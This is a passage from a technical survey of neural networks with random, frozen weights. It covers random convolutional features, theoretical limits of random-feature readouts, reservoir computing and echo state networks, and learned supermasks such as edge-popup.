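where $\hat f(\omega)$ and $\hat x(\omega)$ are the strengths of pattern $\omega$ in the filter and the patch. For a patch of fixed total strength, the output is largest when the patch consists entirely of the pattern that is strongest in the filter. The position of the stripes does not appear in the formula, so sliding them sideways changes nothing. Even a random filter has a strongest pattern. The unit therefore prefers stripes of one orientation and spacing, wherever they lie, which is what engineers try to achieve with hand-designed filters. Without the wrap-around, stripes are still nearly the best input, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the width of the patch.

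The theorem describes the input that activates a unit most strongly, but this does not guarantee good classification. Saxe and colleagues therefore tested the role of convolution directly by giving every position its own random filter. They compared 11 architectures on greyscale versions of NORB (photographs of toys from many angles) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). Sharing one filter across positions raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on NORB and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The networks without sharing still beat a classifier trained on raw pixels, which scored 72.6% on NORB and 28.2% on CIFAR-10. These networks kept the small patches, squaring and pooling, so convolution explains only part of the random features' performance.

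Training improved every architecture. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy and the best random one 53.2%. But many trained networks scored below random ones with better filter and pooling sizes, so choosing the architecture could matter as much as training the filters. On the standard NORB dataset, a random network reached 95.2%, against 96.1% for the trained network whose design it followed. The random network had 48 sets of filter responses and the trained one 16, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of training. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) argues that the number of hidden units may matter more than the learning algorithm.

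### Recent comparisons with visual cortex

Neuroscientists use a similar method to measure how much of the brain's response to images a network's architecture can explain. They show people images in a scanner, compute a network's features for the same images, and fit a readout that predicts the response at each point in the brain. Farahat (2025) concludes in a thesis chapter that sufficiently complex random convolutional networks predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), networks with ordinary supervised training predicted V1, the first visual area of the cortex, only modestly better than networks with random weights. Handcrafted filters did much better than the learned models.

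*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes random networks that match the brain better than pretrained classifiers do. However, an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for this match, so the architectures were fitted to brain data even though the weights were not.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, also found that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one, without fitting a readout. He measured how different the network's responses were for each pair of images, did the same for V1, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one. The untrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.0%, which is chance level for ten categories, compared with 75.0% after training. However,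 its output layer was random too, so this accuracy does not measure what a trained readout could do with random features.

Leutenegger has since withdrawn his claim that the lead was robust. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), he traced the lead to a pattern of V1 activity shared by all the images. Removing this pattern cut the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, with eight people, none of 28 versions of the analysis favoured the untrained network under the standard normalisation. When he fitted a ridge readout instead, the trained network predicted V1 better in both datasets, at every level of spatial detail he tried. The paper is a single-author preprint, and he already knew some of the results when he ran the main analysis.

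Predicting V1 is a weak test of learned features. In Leutenegger's ridge comparison, a simple baseline built from maps of brightness and local contrast predicted V1 better than every network did. In the earlier pairwise analysis, a single brightness value per image scored 0.054, about the same as the untrained network.

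## What random features provably cannot do efficiently

A trained readout can only form weighted sums of its features. With $r$ features, these sums span a space of at most $r$ dimensions, and the random draw of weights fixes that space before training starts. Some simple functions therefore need an enormous number of random features, even though an ordinary trained network learns them easily.

### Counting what a readout can reach

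Suppose that $g_1, \dots, g_t$ are functions of the input, each with a mean square of 1, and that any two are uncorrelated (their product averages to zero). A readout on $r$ features can reproduce some fraction of each function's mean square. These fractions add up to at most $r$, however the features were drawn.

To see why, take uncorrelated functions $e_1, \dots, e_r$ of mean square 1 that span everything the readout can compute. Write $\langle e, g\rangle$ for the average of the product $eg$ over the inputs. The readout captures a fraction $\sum_i \langle e_i, g_j\rangle^2$ of $g_j$. For each $e_i$, the squares $\langle e_i, g_j\rangle^2$ over all $j$ add up to at most the mean square of $e_i$, which is 1. The fractions captured of all $t$ functions $g_j$ therefore add up to at most $r$, an average of at most $r/t$ per function.

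The limitation is mildest for linear functions. The $d$ coordinates of a Gaussian input are uncorrelated, so $r$ features capture at most $r/d$ of a coordinate's variance on average. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved a related bound for any fixed target $w^*\cdot x$, where $w^*$ is a unit vector. With at most $d/2$ features of the form $w_i \cdot x$, whose directions are drawn uniformly at random, the squared error is at least 1/4 except with exponentially small probability. A single trained unit can learn the same target because training can turn its weight vector to match $w^*$.

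Parities require many more features. A string of 20 bits has $2^{20}$, or about a million, subsets of positions, and each subset has its own parity (whether the number of ones in it is odd). Coded as ±1, these parities are all uncorrelated on random strings, so ten thousand features of any kind capture less than 1% of a parity on average. But gradient descent also has difficulty learning parities of large subsets, so they don't show that trained features can do better than random ones. Showing that requires a family of functions that is just as large and nearly as uncorrelated, but easy to learn by training the weights.

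### A single ReLU neuron

Yehudai and Shamir built such a family from ReLU neurons. Their target is a single neuron, $[w^*\cdot x + b^*]_+$, where $[z]_+$ is the ReLU and $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector with $d$ entries. The random features can be any functions of the form $f_i(Wx)$, where the rows of $W$ are random unit vectors. This includes the hidden units of networks of any depth, if the first layer is a random matrix and the features' sizes are at most exponential in $d$.

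The theorem holds for every sufficiently large $d$. For some bias $b^*$ of size at most $6d^4+1$ and every $w^*$ of length $d^3$, the following is true of almost every draw: if a readout with weights $u_i$ achieves a mean squared error of 1/50 or less, then

$$r \cdot \max_i |u_i| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

for a positive constant $c$. Either the number of features or the largest output weight must be exponential in the dimension. The proof leaves $c$ unspecified, so the theorem gives no figure for a particular $d$. A second theorem drops the requirement that features have the form $f_i(Wx)$ and allows any distribution of features at all, but it guarantees only that some neuron of this size is hard.

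The proof starts from a triangle wave $\psi$, which zigzags between −1 and 1. Applied to $w \cdot x$ with $w$ of length $d$, it gives a function with many narrow stripes perpendicular to $w$. Stripes in different directions are almost uncorrelated. For cosine waves the exact figure is easy to work out. The average of $\cos(w\cdot x)\cos(v\cdot x)$ over Gaussian inputs is

$$\tfrac12 e^{-\|w-v\|^2/2} + \tfrac12 e^{-\|w+v\|^2/2}$$

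which equals $e^{-d^2}$ when $w$ and $v$ are perpendicular and both have length $d$. For the triangle wave, Yehudai and Shamir proved that any fixed function $f$ has a squared correlation with the wave of at most $20\|f\|^2e^{-cd}$, averaged over the direction of $w$. Features chosen without knowledge of $w$ cannot line up with more than a tiny fraction of the possible directions.

A weighted sum of $r$ such features therefore has a correlation with the wave of at most $r \max_i|u_i|\,e^{-cd}$, after an adjustment of the constant. Since the wave has a mean square of at least 1/6, the squared error is at least

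$$\tfrac16 - 2\,r\max_i|u_i|\,e^{-cd}$$

which stays large unless $r\max_i|u_i|$ is exponential. To carry this over to one neuron, the proof writes the wave as a sum of about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons that share the direction $w$ and differ only in their biases. If the features could approximate every one of these neurons accurately, they could also approximate the sum. So at least one neuron must be hard. Finally, Gaussian inputs and random unit vectors look the same after any rotation, so a neuron that is hard in one direction is equally hard in all of them.

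Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the output weights was unnecessary. In *Approximate is Good Enough*, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved this for the theorem about arbitrary features. They extended the counting argument to functions that are only nearly uncorrelated, and found exponentially many triangle waves with tiny pairwise correlations. A feature space that approximates all of these waves needs exponentially many dimensions, however large the output weights are.

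Gradient descent can efficiently learn a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs. Existing proofs usually leave out the bias, but Yehudai and Shamir did not expect including it to be a real obstacle. The target has only $d+1$ parameters, and each gradient step can turn the trained neuron's weight vector towards the target's.

The theorem's exponential lower bound applies to very precise approximation. The target neuron's weight vector has length $d^3$, so its outputs are very large and a squared error of 1/50 is tiny in comparison. If we divide everything by $d^3$, the target becomes a neuron of ordinary size and the permitted squared error becomes $1/(50d^6)$, or $2\times10^{-14}$ for $d=100$. The number of features needed for a rough approximation depends on how much of the target consists of low-degree polynomials.

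### Features and polynomial degree

Yehudai and Shamir also proved that networks close to their random initialization can learn low-degree polynomials. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and inputs of length at most 1. With enough hidden units, stochastic gradient descent reaches a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best polynomial of degree $k$ with bounded coefficients. The first-layer weights barely change, so the network does at least about as well as a readout on random features. The proof applies a sampling argument like Rahimi and Recht's to the polynomial. For any fixed $k$, the required number of units is polynomial in $d$, but the bound is very loose and grows as $d^{48}$ for quadratics.

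Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, found the right exponent for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. They assumed unlimited training data and hidden units with random unit weight vectors. If the number of features $N$ lies between $d^{\ell+\delta}$ and $d^{\ell+1-\delta}$, for a whole number $\ell$ and any small fixed $\delta>0$, the lowest squared error that a readout can reach is

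$$\|P_{>\ell}f\|^2$$

up to a remainder that vanishes as $d$ grows. Here $P_{>\ell}f$ is what remains of the target $f$ after subtracting the best polynomial of degree at most $\ell$. About $d^\ell$ features thus capture the part of degree $\ell$ or less and nothing above it. The activation function must itself contain polynomial components of every degree up to $\ell$. A plain ReLU is a linear function plus an even one, so it lacks the cubic component, and Ghorbani and colleagues used a ReLU shifted by 0.5 in their experiments.

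For $d=100$, fitting quadratics takes on the order of $100^2 = 10{,}000$ features, and fitting cubics a million. These figures are rough because the theorem describes the limit of large $d$. The counting argument gives a firmer minimum. On the sphere in 100 dimensions there are about 5,000 uncorrelated quadratic functions and about 170,000 uncorrelated cubic ones, so on average a thousand features can capture at most a fifth of a quadratic and less than 1% of a cubic.

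The same law shows how slowly the error falls for an ordinary ReLU neuron with a unit weight vector and no bias. In high dimensions the neuron's input is close to Gaussian, so we can expand the ReLU in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for a Gaussian variable. The constant part accounts for 31.8% of the neuron's mean square, the linear part for 50%, the quadratic part for 15.9% and the quartic part for 1.3%. There is no cubic part. For $d=100$, this gives:

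| Features needed (order of magnitude) | Highest degree captured | Share of the neuron left over |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1 million | 3 | 2.3% |
| 100 million | 4 | 0.9% |

Reaching any fixed accuracy therefore takes resources polynomial in $d$, but the exponent rises as the accuracy improves. This is consistent with the exponential lower bound because the error permitted there shrinks as $d$ grows.

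Ghorbani and colleagues also tested a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of the first half of the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the second half. With up to 100 dimensions, a readout on random features predicted it no better than a constant guess. For a cubic target that is a sum of separate functions of each coordinate, they changed how they drew the weights, giving each hidden unit a weight vector of random length along one randomly chosen coordinate axis. The error fell well below that of the constant guess. The first-layer weights were still random and frozen, but their distribution suited the target.

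Even with infinitely many features, the number of training examples limits what the model can learn. A kernel machine's weighted sum of similarities $h(x_i\cdot x/d)$ has the same form as a readout on random features, with the training inputs $x_i$ as the random weight vectors. The theorem therefore applies with $n$ examples in place of $N$ features. A kernel machine whose kernel depends only on the angle between inputs needs about $d^3$ examples (a million for $d=100$) to learn anything about $x_1^3 - 3x_1$. The same limit applies to fully connected networks of any depth trained in the lazy regime from Gaussian initial weights, because they behave like such a kernel machine.

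### What one gradient step adds

A small amount of training in the first layer can change these numbers drastically. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a single gradient step on the first layer of a network with one hidden layer, followed by a ridge regression for the readout on fresh data. The number of examples $n$, the input dimension $d$ and the number of units $N$ all grow in proportion. If the columns of $W_0$ hold the units' initial weights, the first step is approximately

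$$W_1 \approx W_0 + c\,X^\top y\,a^\top$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, $y$ holds their labels, and $a$ holds the initial output weights. The vector $X^\top y$ is the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, so it points roughly along the linear part of the target. Every unit moves along this one direction, by an amount proportional to its own output weight.

The result depends on the step size. A small step changes each weight by much less than its initial size. It improves the features, but a readout on them still cannot beat the best linear function of the raw input. With a step larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, the total change is comparable in size to the initial weights. For some targets that depend on a single direction of the input, the readout can then do better than any linear function. No readout on the initial random features can do this when $n$, $d$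 and $N$ are proportional.

A small step can also be hard to detect. Above a threshold step size, one singular value separates from the random bulk, which keeps its shape. Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the random range in the limit, so no outlier appears. Yet Ba and colleagues proved that even such a step lowers the readout's error if the activation function is odd and both it and the target have a linear part. Looking only for outliers in this matrix would miss the training, much as it did in the lazy network of Thamm and colleagues.

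Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, worked out how many training examples one gradient step on the first layer can save. Their targets are polynomials of degree $p$ that depend on only $r$ directions out of $d$. They subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels, take one large gradient step on the first layer, give the units random biases, and then train only the readout.

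The weight decay is chosen to cancel the initial weights exactly, which leaves only the gradient in the first layer. To leading order, the gradient for unit $j$ is proportional to $Hw_j$, where $w_j$ is its initial random weight vector and $H$ is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. The target does not vary along irrelevant directions, so multiplying by $H$ removes them from $w_j$ and leaves a random vector in the span of the $r$ relevant directions. Training the readout is then a random-features problem in $r$ dimensions instead of $d$, and about $r^p$ units are enough. The units still differ from one another because their initial weights were different.

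The procedure needs about $d^2r + dr^p$ examples, compared with $d^p$ for a fixed kernel. For a quartic that depends on 2 of 100 directions, these formulas give 21,600 and 100 million examples. Both leave out constants, and the first also leaves out logarithms and a factor for how evenly $H$ covers the relevant directions. If a new target depends on the same directions, retraining the readout takes about $r^p$ further examples, regardless of $d$.

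This works only if $H$ covers all the relevant directions. For example, $z^3 - 3z$, where $z$ is the input's component along a hidden direction, has second derivative $6z$, which averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. The gradient step then has no quadratic signal. Damian and colleagues proved a lower bound for polynomials that depend on one hidden direction and violate this condition. The bound suggests that any gradient-based method needs at least about $d^{p/2}$ examples to learn them, though converting the bound into a number of examples is heuristic.

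Longer training can find relevant inputs one after another. Consider 100 random inputs that are each 1 or −1, and the target

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

Only $x_1$ correlates with the target on its own, so training first makes some units respond to it. Once a unit depends on $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ produces a gradient for its weight on $x_2$, and the last term then does the same for $x_3$. Abbe and colleagues say that a target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable to those before it. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone lacks this property. As Damian and colleagues describe the result, very wide networks whose weights move far from their initial values can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to $d$ if and only if the target has the property.

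A fixed kernel cannot learn the staircase in this way. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 products of three different inputs, all uncorrelated with one another. A kernel machine trained on 10,000 examples forms weighted sums of 10,000 similarity functions that do not depend on the labels. If its kernel treats all inputs alike, the machine captures at most about 6% of $x_1x_2x_3$ on average, regardless of the target's other terms.

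### Networks outside these lower bounds

All of these lower bounds require that training choose only the final weighted sum. A trained embedding breaks this condition. Suppose that a frozen random unit with weight vector $w$ receives $Ex$ instead of $x$, where $E$ is a trained matrix. The unit computes

$$[w\cdot Ex]_+ = [(E^\top w)\cdot x]_+$$

If training reaches $E = w\,{w^*}^\top/\|w\|^2$, then $E^\top w = w^*$, and one random unit reproduces the target neuron exactly, apart from its bias. This removes the exponential requirement even though $w$ never changes. A random transformer is similarly flexible because its trained embedding determines which vectors enter the frozen layers.

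These limits apply to some masks and trained scales but not others. Removing a whole hidden unit gains nothing, because it is the same as setting the unit's readout weight to zero. But a mask on individual first-layer weights can change the direction a unit responds to. For example, keeping only the weight on the third input makes a unit with a random direction respond to that input alone. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number only multiplies its output, which the readout could already do. But a trained shift moves the point where the unit switches on, and scales placed before a further frozen layer change the mixtures that layer computes. The readout cannot reproduce either effect with the original features.

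The exponential bounds also concern squared error. A classifier only has to put its output on the right side of a cut-off, which can take far less precision. Kamath and colleagues showed that proving a bound of similar strength for classification, for any explicitly described family of functions, would settle a long-standing open problem about the size of two-layer threshold circuits, so such a proof is likely to be difficult. They proved a weaker bound for predicting a single unknown bit out of $n$. A direct search over the candidates needs about $\log n$ examples, while a linear readout on features chosen in advance needs a number proportional to $n$.

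All of these theorems are compatible with a trained network still using its random initial weights. In the network of Ba and colleagues, almost all of each unit's input still comes from its initial weights after a small gradient step. The ridge regression fits the readout to the features these weights produce, so the trained readout works only with that particular draw of initial weights.

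## Reservoir computing

The random features described so far depend on a single input. Speech, sensor readings and text arrive as sequences, and the right output often depends on what came earlier. A recurrent network can use earlier inputs because it feeds the values of its units back into the same units at the next step. In reservoir computing, the recurrent network, called the reservoir, has random, frozen weights, and training adjusts only a readout.

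At each step $t$, the reservoir combines its previous state with the new input:

$$r(t) = \tanh\big(W r(t-1) + W_{\text{in}}\, x(t)\big)$$

The state $r(t)$ has one number per unit, $x(t)$ is the input, and $W$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ are the frozen random matrices. The function tanh squashes each sum to between −1 and 1. Since $r(t-1)$ depends on $x(t-1)$ and $r(t-2)$, and so on backwards, each unit computes a random nonlinear feature of the whole input history. The readout $y(t) = W_{\text{out}}\, r(t)$ combines these features.

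Two groups developed this method independently. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, presented echo state networks as an engineering tool. Wolfgang Maass and colleagues published liquid state machines in 2002 as a model of computation in the brain. Grezes (2025) explains in *Reservoir Computing* that liquid state machines use neurons that communicate by brief pulses and wiring modelled on biology, so they are slower to simulate and less common in engineering. Ordinary training of recurrent networks was slow because it sent gradients back through every time step. Schiller and Steil later noticed that this training mostly changed the output weights. A reservoir does not have to be a neural network. In one experiment that Grezes describes, researchers sent inputs into a bucket of water and trained a pattern recognizer on the waves.

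### Building and training a reservoir

In Jaeger's first example, the input is a sine wave and the target is half its seventh power. The steps are:

1. Draw $W$. The reservoir has 100 units, and 95% of the weights are zero. Sparse connections help different parts of the reservoir to behave differently.
2. Scale $W$ so that the reservoir forgets its starting state. Here this makes each nonzero weight 0.4 or −0.4.
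3. Draw the input weights, each 1 or −1.
4. Run the reservoir on the training input for 300 steps and discard the first 100, when the state may still depend on where it started.
5. Fit the readout to the remaining states by linear regression.

The last step now usually uses ridge regression. The formula is the same as for random features, except that each row of $Z$ holds the reservoir's state at one time step.

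The trained network's mean squared error was $3.7\times10^{-15}$ on test data. The task suits the reservoir because tanh units driven by a sine wave produce waves at odd multiples of its frequency, and the seventh power of a sine is a sum of such waves. The test also used the same sine wave as training, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform on new inputs.

Engineers still use this procedure. *Hand Gesture Recognition from Doppler Radar Signals Using Echo State Networks* (2026) describes a classifier that runs a whole radar recording through a fixed random reservoir and applies a trained readout to the final state. Each reservoir unit keeps a fixed share of its previous value at every step, which slows its response and lengthens its memory.

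### Forgetting the starting state

A reservoir has the echo state property if the input history alone determines its current state. Two copies that start in different states will then converge if they receive the same inputs. Without this property, the same input sequence could produce different outputs depending on an arbitrary starting state.

The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so one step multiplies the distance between the two copies by at most the largest singular value of $W$. If this value is below 1, the copies must converge. Jaeger found this condition much stricter than necessary. In practice, people usually use the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $W$, which gives the long-run rate at which a vector grows or shrinks when repeatedly multiplied by $W$. For a large Gaussian matrix with $N$ rows and entries of variance $1/N$, the spectral radius is about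 1 and the largest singular value is about 2. Guaranteeing convergence therefore requires weights about half as large as those that keep the spectral radius below 1. In all of Jaeger's experiments, standard networks with a spectral radius below 1 had the echo state property.

Jaeger also proved that a spectral radius above 1 rules out the echo state property if zero is a possible input. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) treats a radius below 1 as necessary in general, but Jaeger's original report contains a counterexample. A single tanh unit with $W = 2$ and an input weight of 1 has a spectral radius of 2. With zero input, it settles at 0.96 or −0.96 depending on where it starts. If the input always lies between 3 and 4, the sum inside the tanh is at least $3 - 2 = 1$, where the slope of tanh is at most 0.42. Each step then multiplies the distance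 between two copies of the unit with different starting states by at most 0.84, so the effect of the starting state soon fades.

A spectral radius below 1 is not sufficient either. Consider two units with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 10 \\ -1.6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0, so without the tanh any starting state would vanish after two steps. With the tanh and zero input, the state (0.1, 0.1) decays to zero, but (1, 1) settles near (1.00, 0.98). The large weights would cancel in a linear network, but the tanh prevents this by squashing the values between steps. Random draws rarely produce such a matrix, and it is easy to check directly by running two copies of the network from different starting states and seeing whether they converge.

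For bounded inputs, the echo state property also implies fading memory. We can determine the current state to a given precision from a limited number of recent inputs, each known to limited precision.

### How much a reservoir remembers

Memory is easiest to analyse without the tanh. Take a single linear unit, $r_1(t) = 0.9\,r_1(t-1) + x(t)$. Each step multiplies what remains of an old input by 0.9, so an input keeps about 12% of its size after 20 steps and 0.003% after 100. The unit adds all these remnants together, and a readout on this unit alone cannot separate them. Now add a second unit, $r_2$, with a factor of 0.5. The difference between the two units is

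$$r_1(t) - r_2(t) = 0.4\,x(t-1) + 0.56\,x(t-2) + \dots$$

The current input has cancelled out. With more units, a readout can cancel more terms and recover the input from a chosen earlier step.

Linear memory capacity measures how well a reservoir retains past inputs. For each delay $k$, we train a readout to reproduce the delayed input $x(t-k)$ and record the fraction of the variance the readout captures. The capacity is the sum of these fractions over all delays. Jaeger proved that the capacity cannot exceed the number of units $N$ if the inputs are independent of one another. The counting argument from the previous section gives the same bound, because the delayed inputs are uncorrelated.

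A linear reservoir can reach this limit. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* cites a proof that the reservoir's capacity equals the rank of the matrix with columns $W_{\text{in}}, WW_{\text{in}}, \dots, W^{N-1}W_{\text{in}}$. If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, this rank is $N$ with probability 1. Many published simulations nevertheless report a lower capacity. One practical limit is rounding. If each step multiplies an input by 0.9, after 350 steps the input has shrunk to about $10^{-16}$ of its original size, which is the limit of standard double-precision arithmetic. A reservoir of a thousand such units therefore cannot recover its last thousand inputs on a real computer, even if its theoretical capacity is a thousand.

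As with any linear random layer, a readout on a linear reservoir can only compute weighted sums of the inputs. The tanh adds nonlinear functions that combine inputs from different times, but the counting bound applies to these too. For example, the last 100 inputs have 4,950 products of two different inputs, all uncorrelated if the inputs are independent with mean zero. A reservoir of 1,000 units can capture at most about 20% of each on average, and only if it captures nothing else. *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* uses information processing capacity, which scores the readout on nonlinear functions of past inputs as well as the inputs themselves. Since the total is limited to $N$, a reservoir that captures more nonlinear functions has less capacity left for plain memory.

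*Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off* makes a more general argument that doesn't assume a linear readout. It follows a tiny change in one input through the network. In a nonlinear reservoir, the change is also multiplied by the slope of the nonlinearity at each step, which cannot add information about the original change. The paper concludes that any nonlinearity degrades memory. However, the inequality it proves allows a nonlinear reservoir to retain as much of this information as a linear one, so it shows only that nonlinearity cannot improve this kind of memory.

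### Universality

With enough units, reservoirs can in principle approximate a very broad class of systems. *Echo state networks are universal* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2018) proves that, for any discrete-time system with fading memory and bounded inputs, and for any error tolerance, some echo state network with a linear readout stays within that tolerance at all times. *Fading memory echo state networks are universal* (2020) strengthens this by showing that the approximating network can itself have the echo state and fading memory properties. These results are plausible because a function of finitely many recent inputs can approximate a system with fading memory, and a network can store those inputs and compute the function.

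These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that a random draw will produce them or that a network of practical size will be large enough.

### Predicting a chaotic signal

Jaeger and Haas (2004) made echo state networks widely known with *Harnessing nonlinearity*, in which they predicted the Mackey–Glass series, an irregular signal used as a standard benchmark. Their reservoir had 1,000 units, 1% of the possible connections and a spectral radius of 0.8, and random weights fed the output back into it. For 3,000 steps, they fed back the correct signal instead of the network's output. They discarded the first 1,000 states, fitted the 1,000 output weights to the rest, and then let the network continue from its own predictions.

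At 84 steps ahead, Jaeger and Haas reported an error 700 times smaller than that of the best earlier method. A refined version averaged 20 reservoirs, each with a readout retrained on a signal that included the network's own small errors. Its typical error was 0.0008% of the signal's standard deviation, roughly 2,400 times smaller than the best earlier method's error of about 2%. They attributed the improvement to the reservoir's long memory, since most earlier methods predicted from a handful of past values. But the signal came from a simulation with almost no numerical error, and no method could reach this accuracy on noisy measurements.

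They also trained reservoirs of only 46 units to recover symbols from a distorted radio signal, drawing 20 new reservoirs for each noise level. At low noise, the average error rate was about a hundred times lower than with earlier methods. Results varied between reservoirs, but the average shows that success did not depend on one lucky draw.

### Reservoirs as language models

Köster and Uchida (2025), in *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, compared reservoirs with transformers at predicting the next character in Shakespeare from the previous 32. The text had 9 million characters, drawn from a set of 59. They trained the models on five sixths of the text and tested them on the rest. They used five sizes of each kind of model, with roughly 15,000 to 155,000 trained weights.

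The plain reservoir had a linear readout. A second version, which Köster and Uchida call an attention-enhanced reservoir, used a small trained network to compute new readout weights from the reservoir's state at every step. Both reservoirs received random character embeddings, while the transformer learned its own. All three models were trained by gradient descent on the same loss, because ridge regression minimizes squared error and requires a lot of computation for large reservoirs.

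| Model | Largest version | Trained weights | Lowest test loss | Equivalent number of equally likely characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16 layers | 155,803 | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| Reservoir with attention readout | 160 units | 155,459 | 1.73 | 5.6 |
| Plain reservoir | 2,600 units | 153,459 | 2.01 | 7.5 |

The attention version came close to the transformer's performance using far fewer random units than the plain reservoir did, so most of its advantage must come from the trained network that reads the state. Both reservoirs overfitted more than the transformer.

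Köster and Uchida report that the reservoirs trained and generated text orders of magnitude faster. However, their timings exclude the time needed to run the reservoir, because they assume fast optical hardware could do this. On an ordinary computer, a dense 2,600 × 2,600 matrix requires 6.8 million multiplications per character, about 44 times as many as the readout. The counts of trained weights also exclude this matrix.

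Other researchers have added reservoirs to language models whose weights are mostly trained. *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) describes a reservoir that carries information from one pass of a pretrained transformer to the next. In *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model*, Shiratsuchi, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2025) modified a recurrent language model with 374 million weights, nearly all restricted to −1, 0 or 1. In every layer, they replaced one trained input matrix with the same frozen random matrix and added the same frozen recurrent matrix. A second version also froze and shared the matrices that control what each layer remembers and outputs.

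Sharing reduced the first version to 351 million weights, of which 2 million were frozen, and the second to 303 million, of which 4 million were frozen. After training on 15 billion tokens, the evaluation loss was 2.995 for the original model, 3.048 for the first version and 3.153 for the second. The typical probability of the correct token was therefore about 5% lower than in the original for the first version and 15% lower for the second. Training time fell by 3.9% and 9.9%, partly because Shiratsuchi and colleagues also merged several operations to reduce memory traffic.

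They describe performance as comparable because the average score on six benchmarks fell only from 40.3 to 39.4. But all three models scored close to chance on two of these, so those two could hardly reveal any loss of ability. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, the score fell from 34.0 to 32.2 and 30.6 in the two frozen versions. The frozen versions were also smaller, and without a fully trained model of the same size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of random weights from that of having fewer weights.

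## Selecting a working network with a learned mask

Random features and reservoirs keep every random weight and train a readout. Training can instead choose which random weights to delete. A mask $M$ holds a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete, and the layer replaces its random weight matrix $W$ with the entry-by-entry product $M \odot W$. The kept weights stay at their random values, and the network needs no trained readout.

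Deletion alone can improve a random network. For example, an output unit that should respond to pictures of the digit 7 might be connected by random weights to several hundred hidden units. Some of these hidden units happen to be more active on sevens than on other digits. About half of them have a positive weight to the output, which helps, and the rest have a negative weight, which hurts. We can delete those negative weights, and also the positive weights from units that are less active on sevens. Roughly half of the connections remain, and all of them help the output distinguish sevens from other digits.

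### The first supermasks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found such masks while studying an earlier result by Frankle and Carbin, who had trained networks, deleted the weights that ended up small, reset the others to their initial values, and trained what was left. Zhou and colleagues tested the masked network before this retraining. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with 266,000 weights classified nearly 40% of the test images correctly, while a random mask left accuracy at chance, about 10%. They call a mask that raises an untrained network's accuracy well above chance a supermask.

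A stricter rule kept only weights that were large at the end of training and had the same sign as at the start. This raised accuracy to 79.3% on MNIST, but only to 24.0% on CIFAR-10 with the best network. Replacing every kept weight with a constant of the same sign gave 86.3% and 41.0%, respectively.

These masks were by-products of ordinary training, but Zhou and colleagues then trained masks directly. Each weight had a probability of being kept, each forward pass drew a new mask from these probabilities, and gradient descent adjusted the probabilities. To make up for the deleted weights, they multiplied each layer's remaining weights by that layer's ratio of total to kept weights. The best masks reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST and 76.5% on CIFAR-10. The same networks with trained weights reached 97.7% and 78.3%.

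### The edge-popup algorithm

Drawing a new mask at every pass has a drawback. In a large network the same subnetwork almost never comes up twice, so the gradients are noisy. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, instead trained a score for each weight and always kept the weights with the highest scores. Their algorithm, edge-popup, works as follows:

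1. Draw the weights at random and freeze them. Give each weight a score, also random at first.
2. In the forward pass, keep the $k$% of weights in each layer with the highest scores and set the others to zero. Compute the output and the loss.
3. In the backward pass, compute a gradient for every score. The choice of the top $k$% has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a score rarely changes the ranking. Edge-popup therefore treats this step as if it passed the scores through unchanged, a trick known as the straight-through estimator.
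4. Move each score against its gradient, including the scores of deleted weights, and repeat with the new top $k$%.

For the connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$, the gradient in step 3 is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, Z_u\, w_{uv}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $I_v$ is the summed input to $v$, $Z_u$ is the output of $u$ and $w_{uv}$ is the frozen weight. Suppose that $\partial L/\partial I_v = -2$, so the loss would fall if $v$ received more input, and that $Z_u = 0.5$. A weight of 0.3 then has a gradient of −0.3, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its score rises by 0.03. The score of a weight of −0.3 falls by the same amount. A deleted weight whose score keeps rising eventually re-enters the network. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that when weights swap places in one layer, the loss on the current batch of examples falls, provided the resulting change is small enough for a linear approximation.

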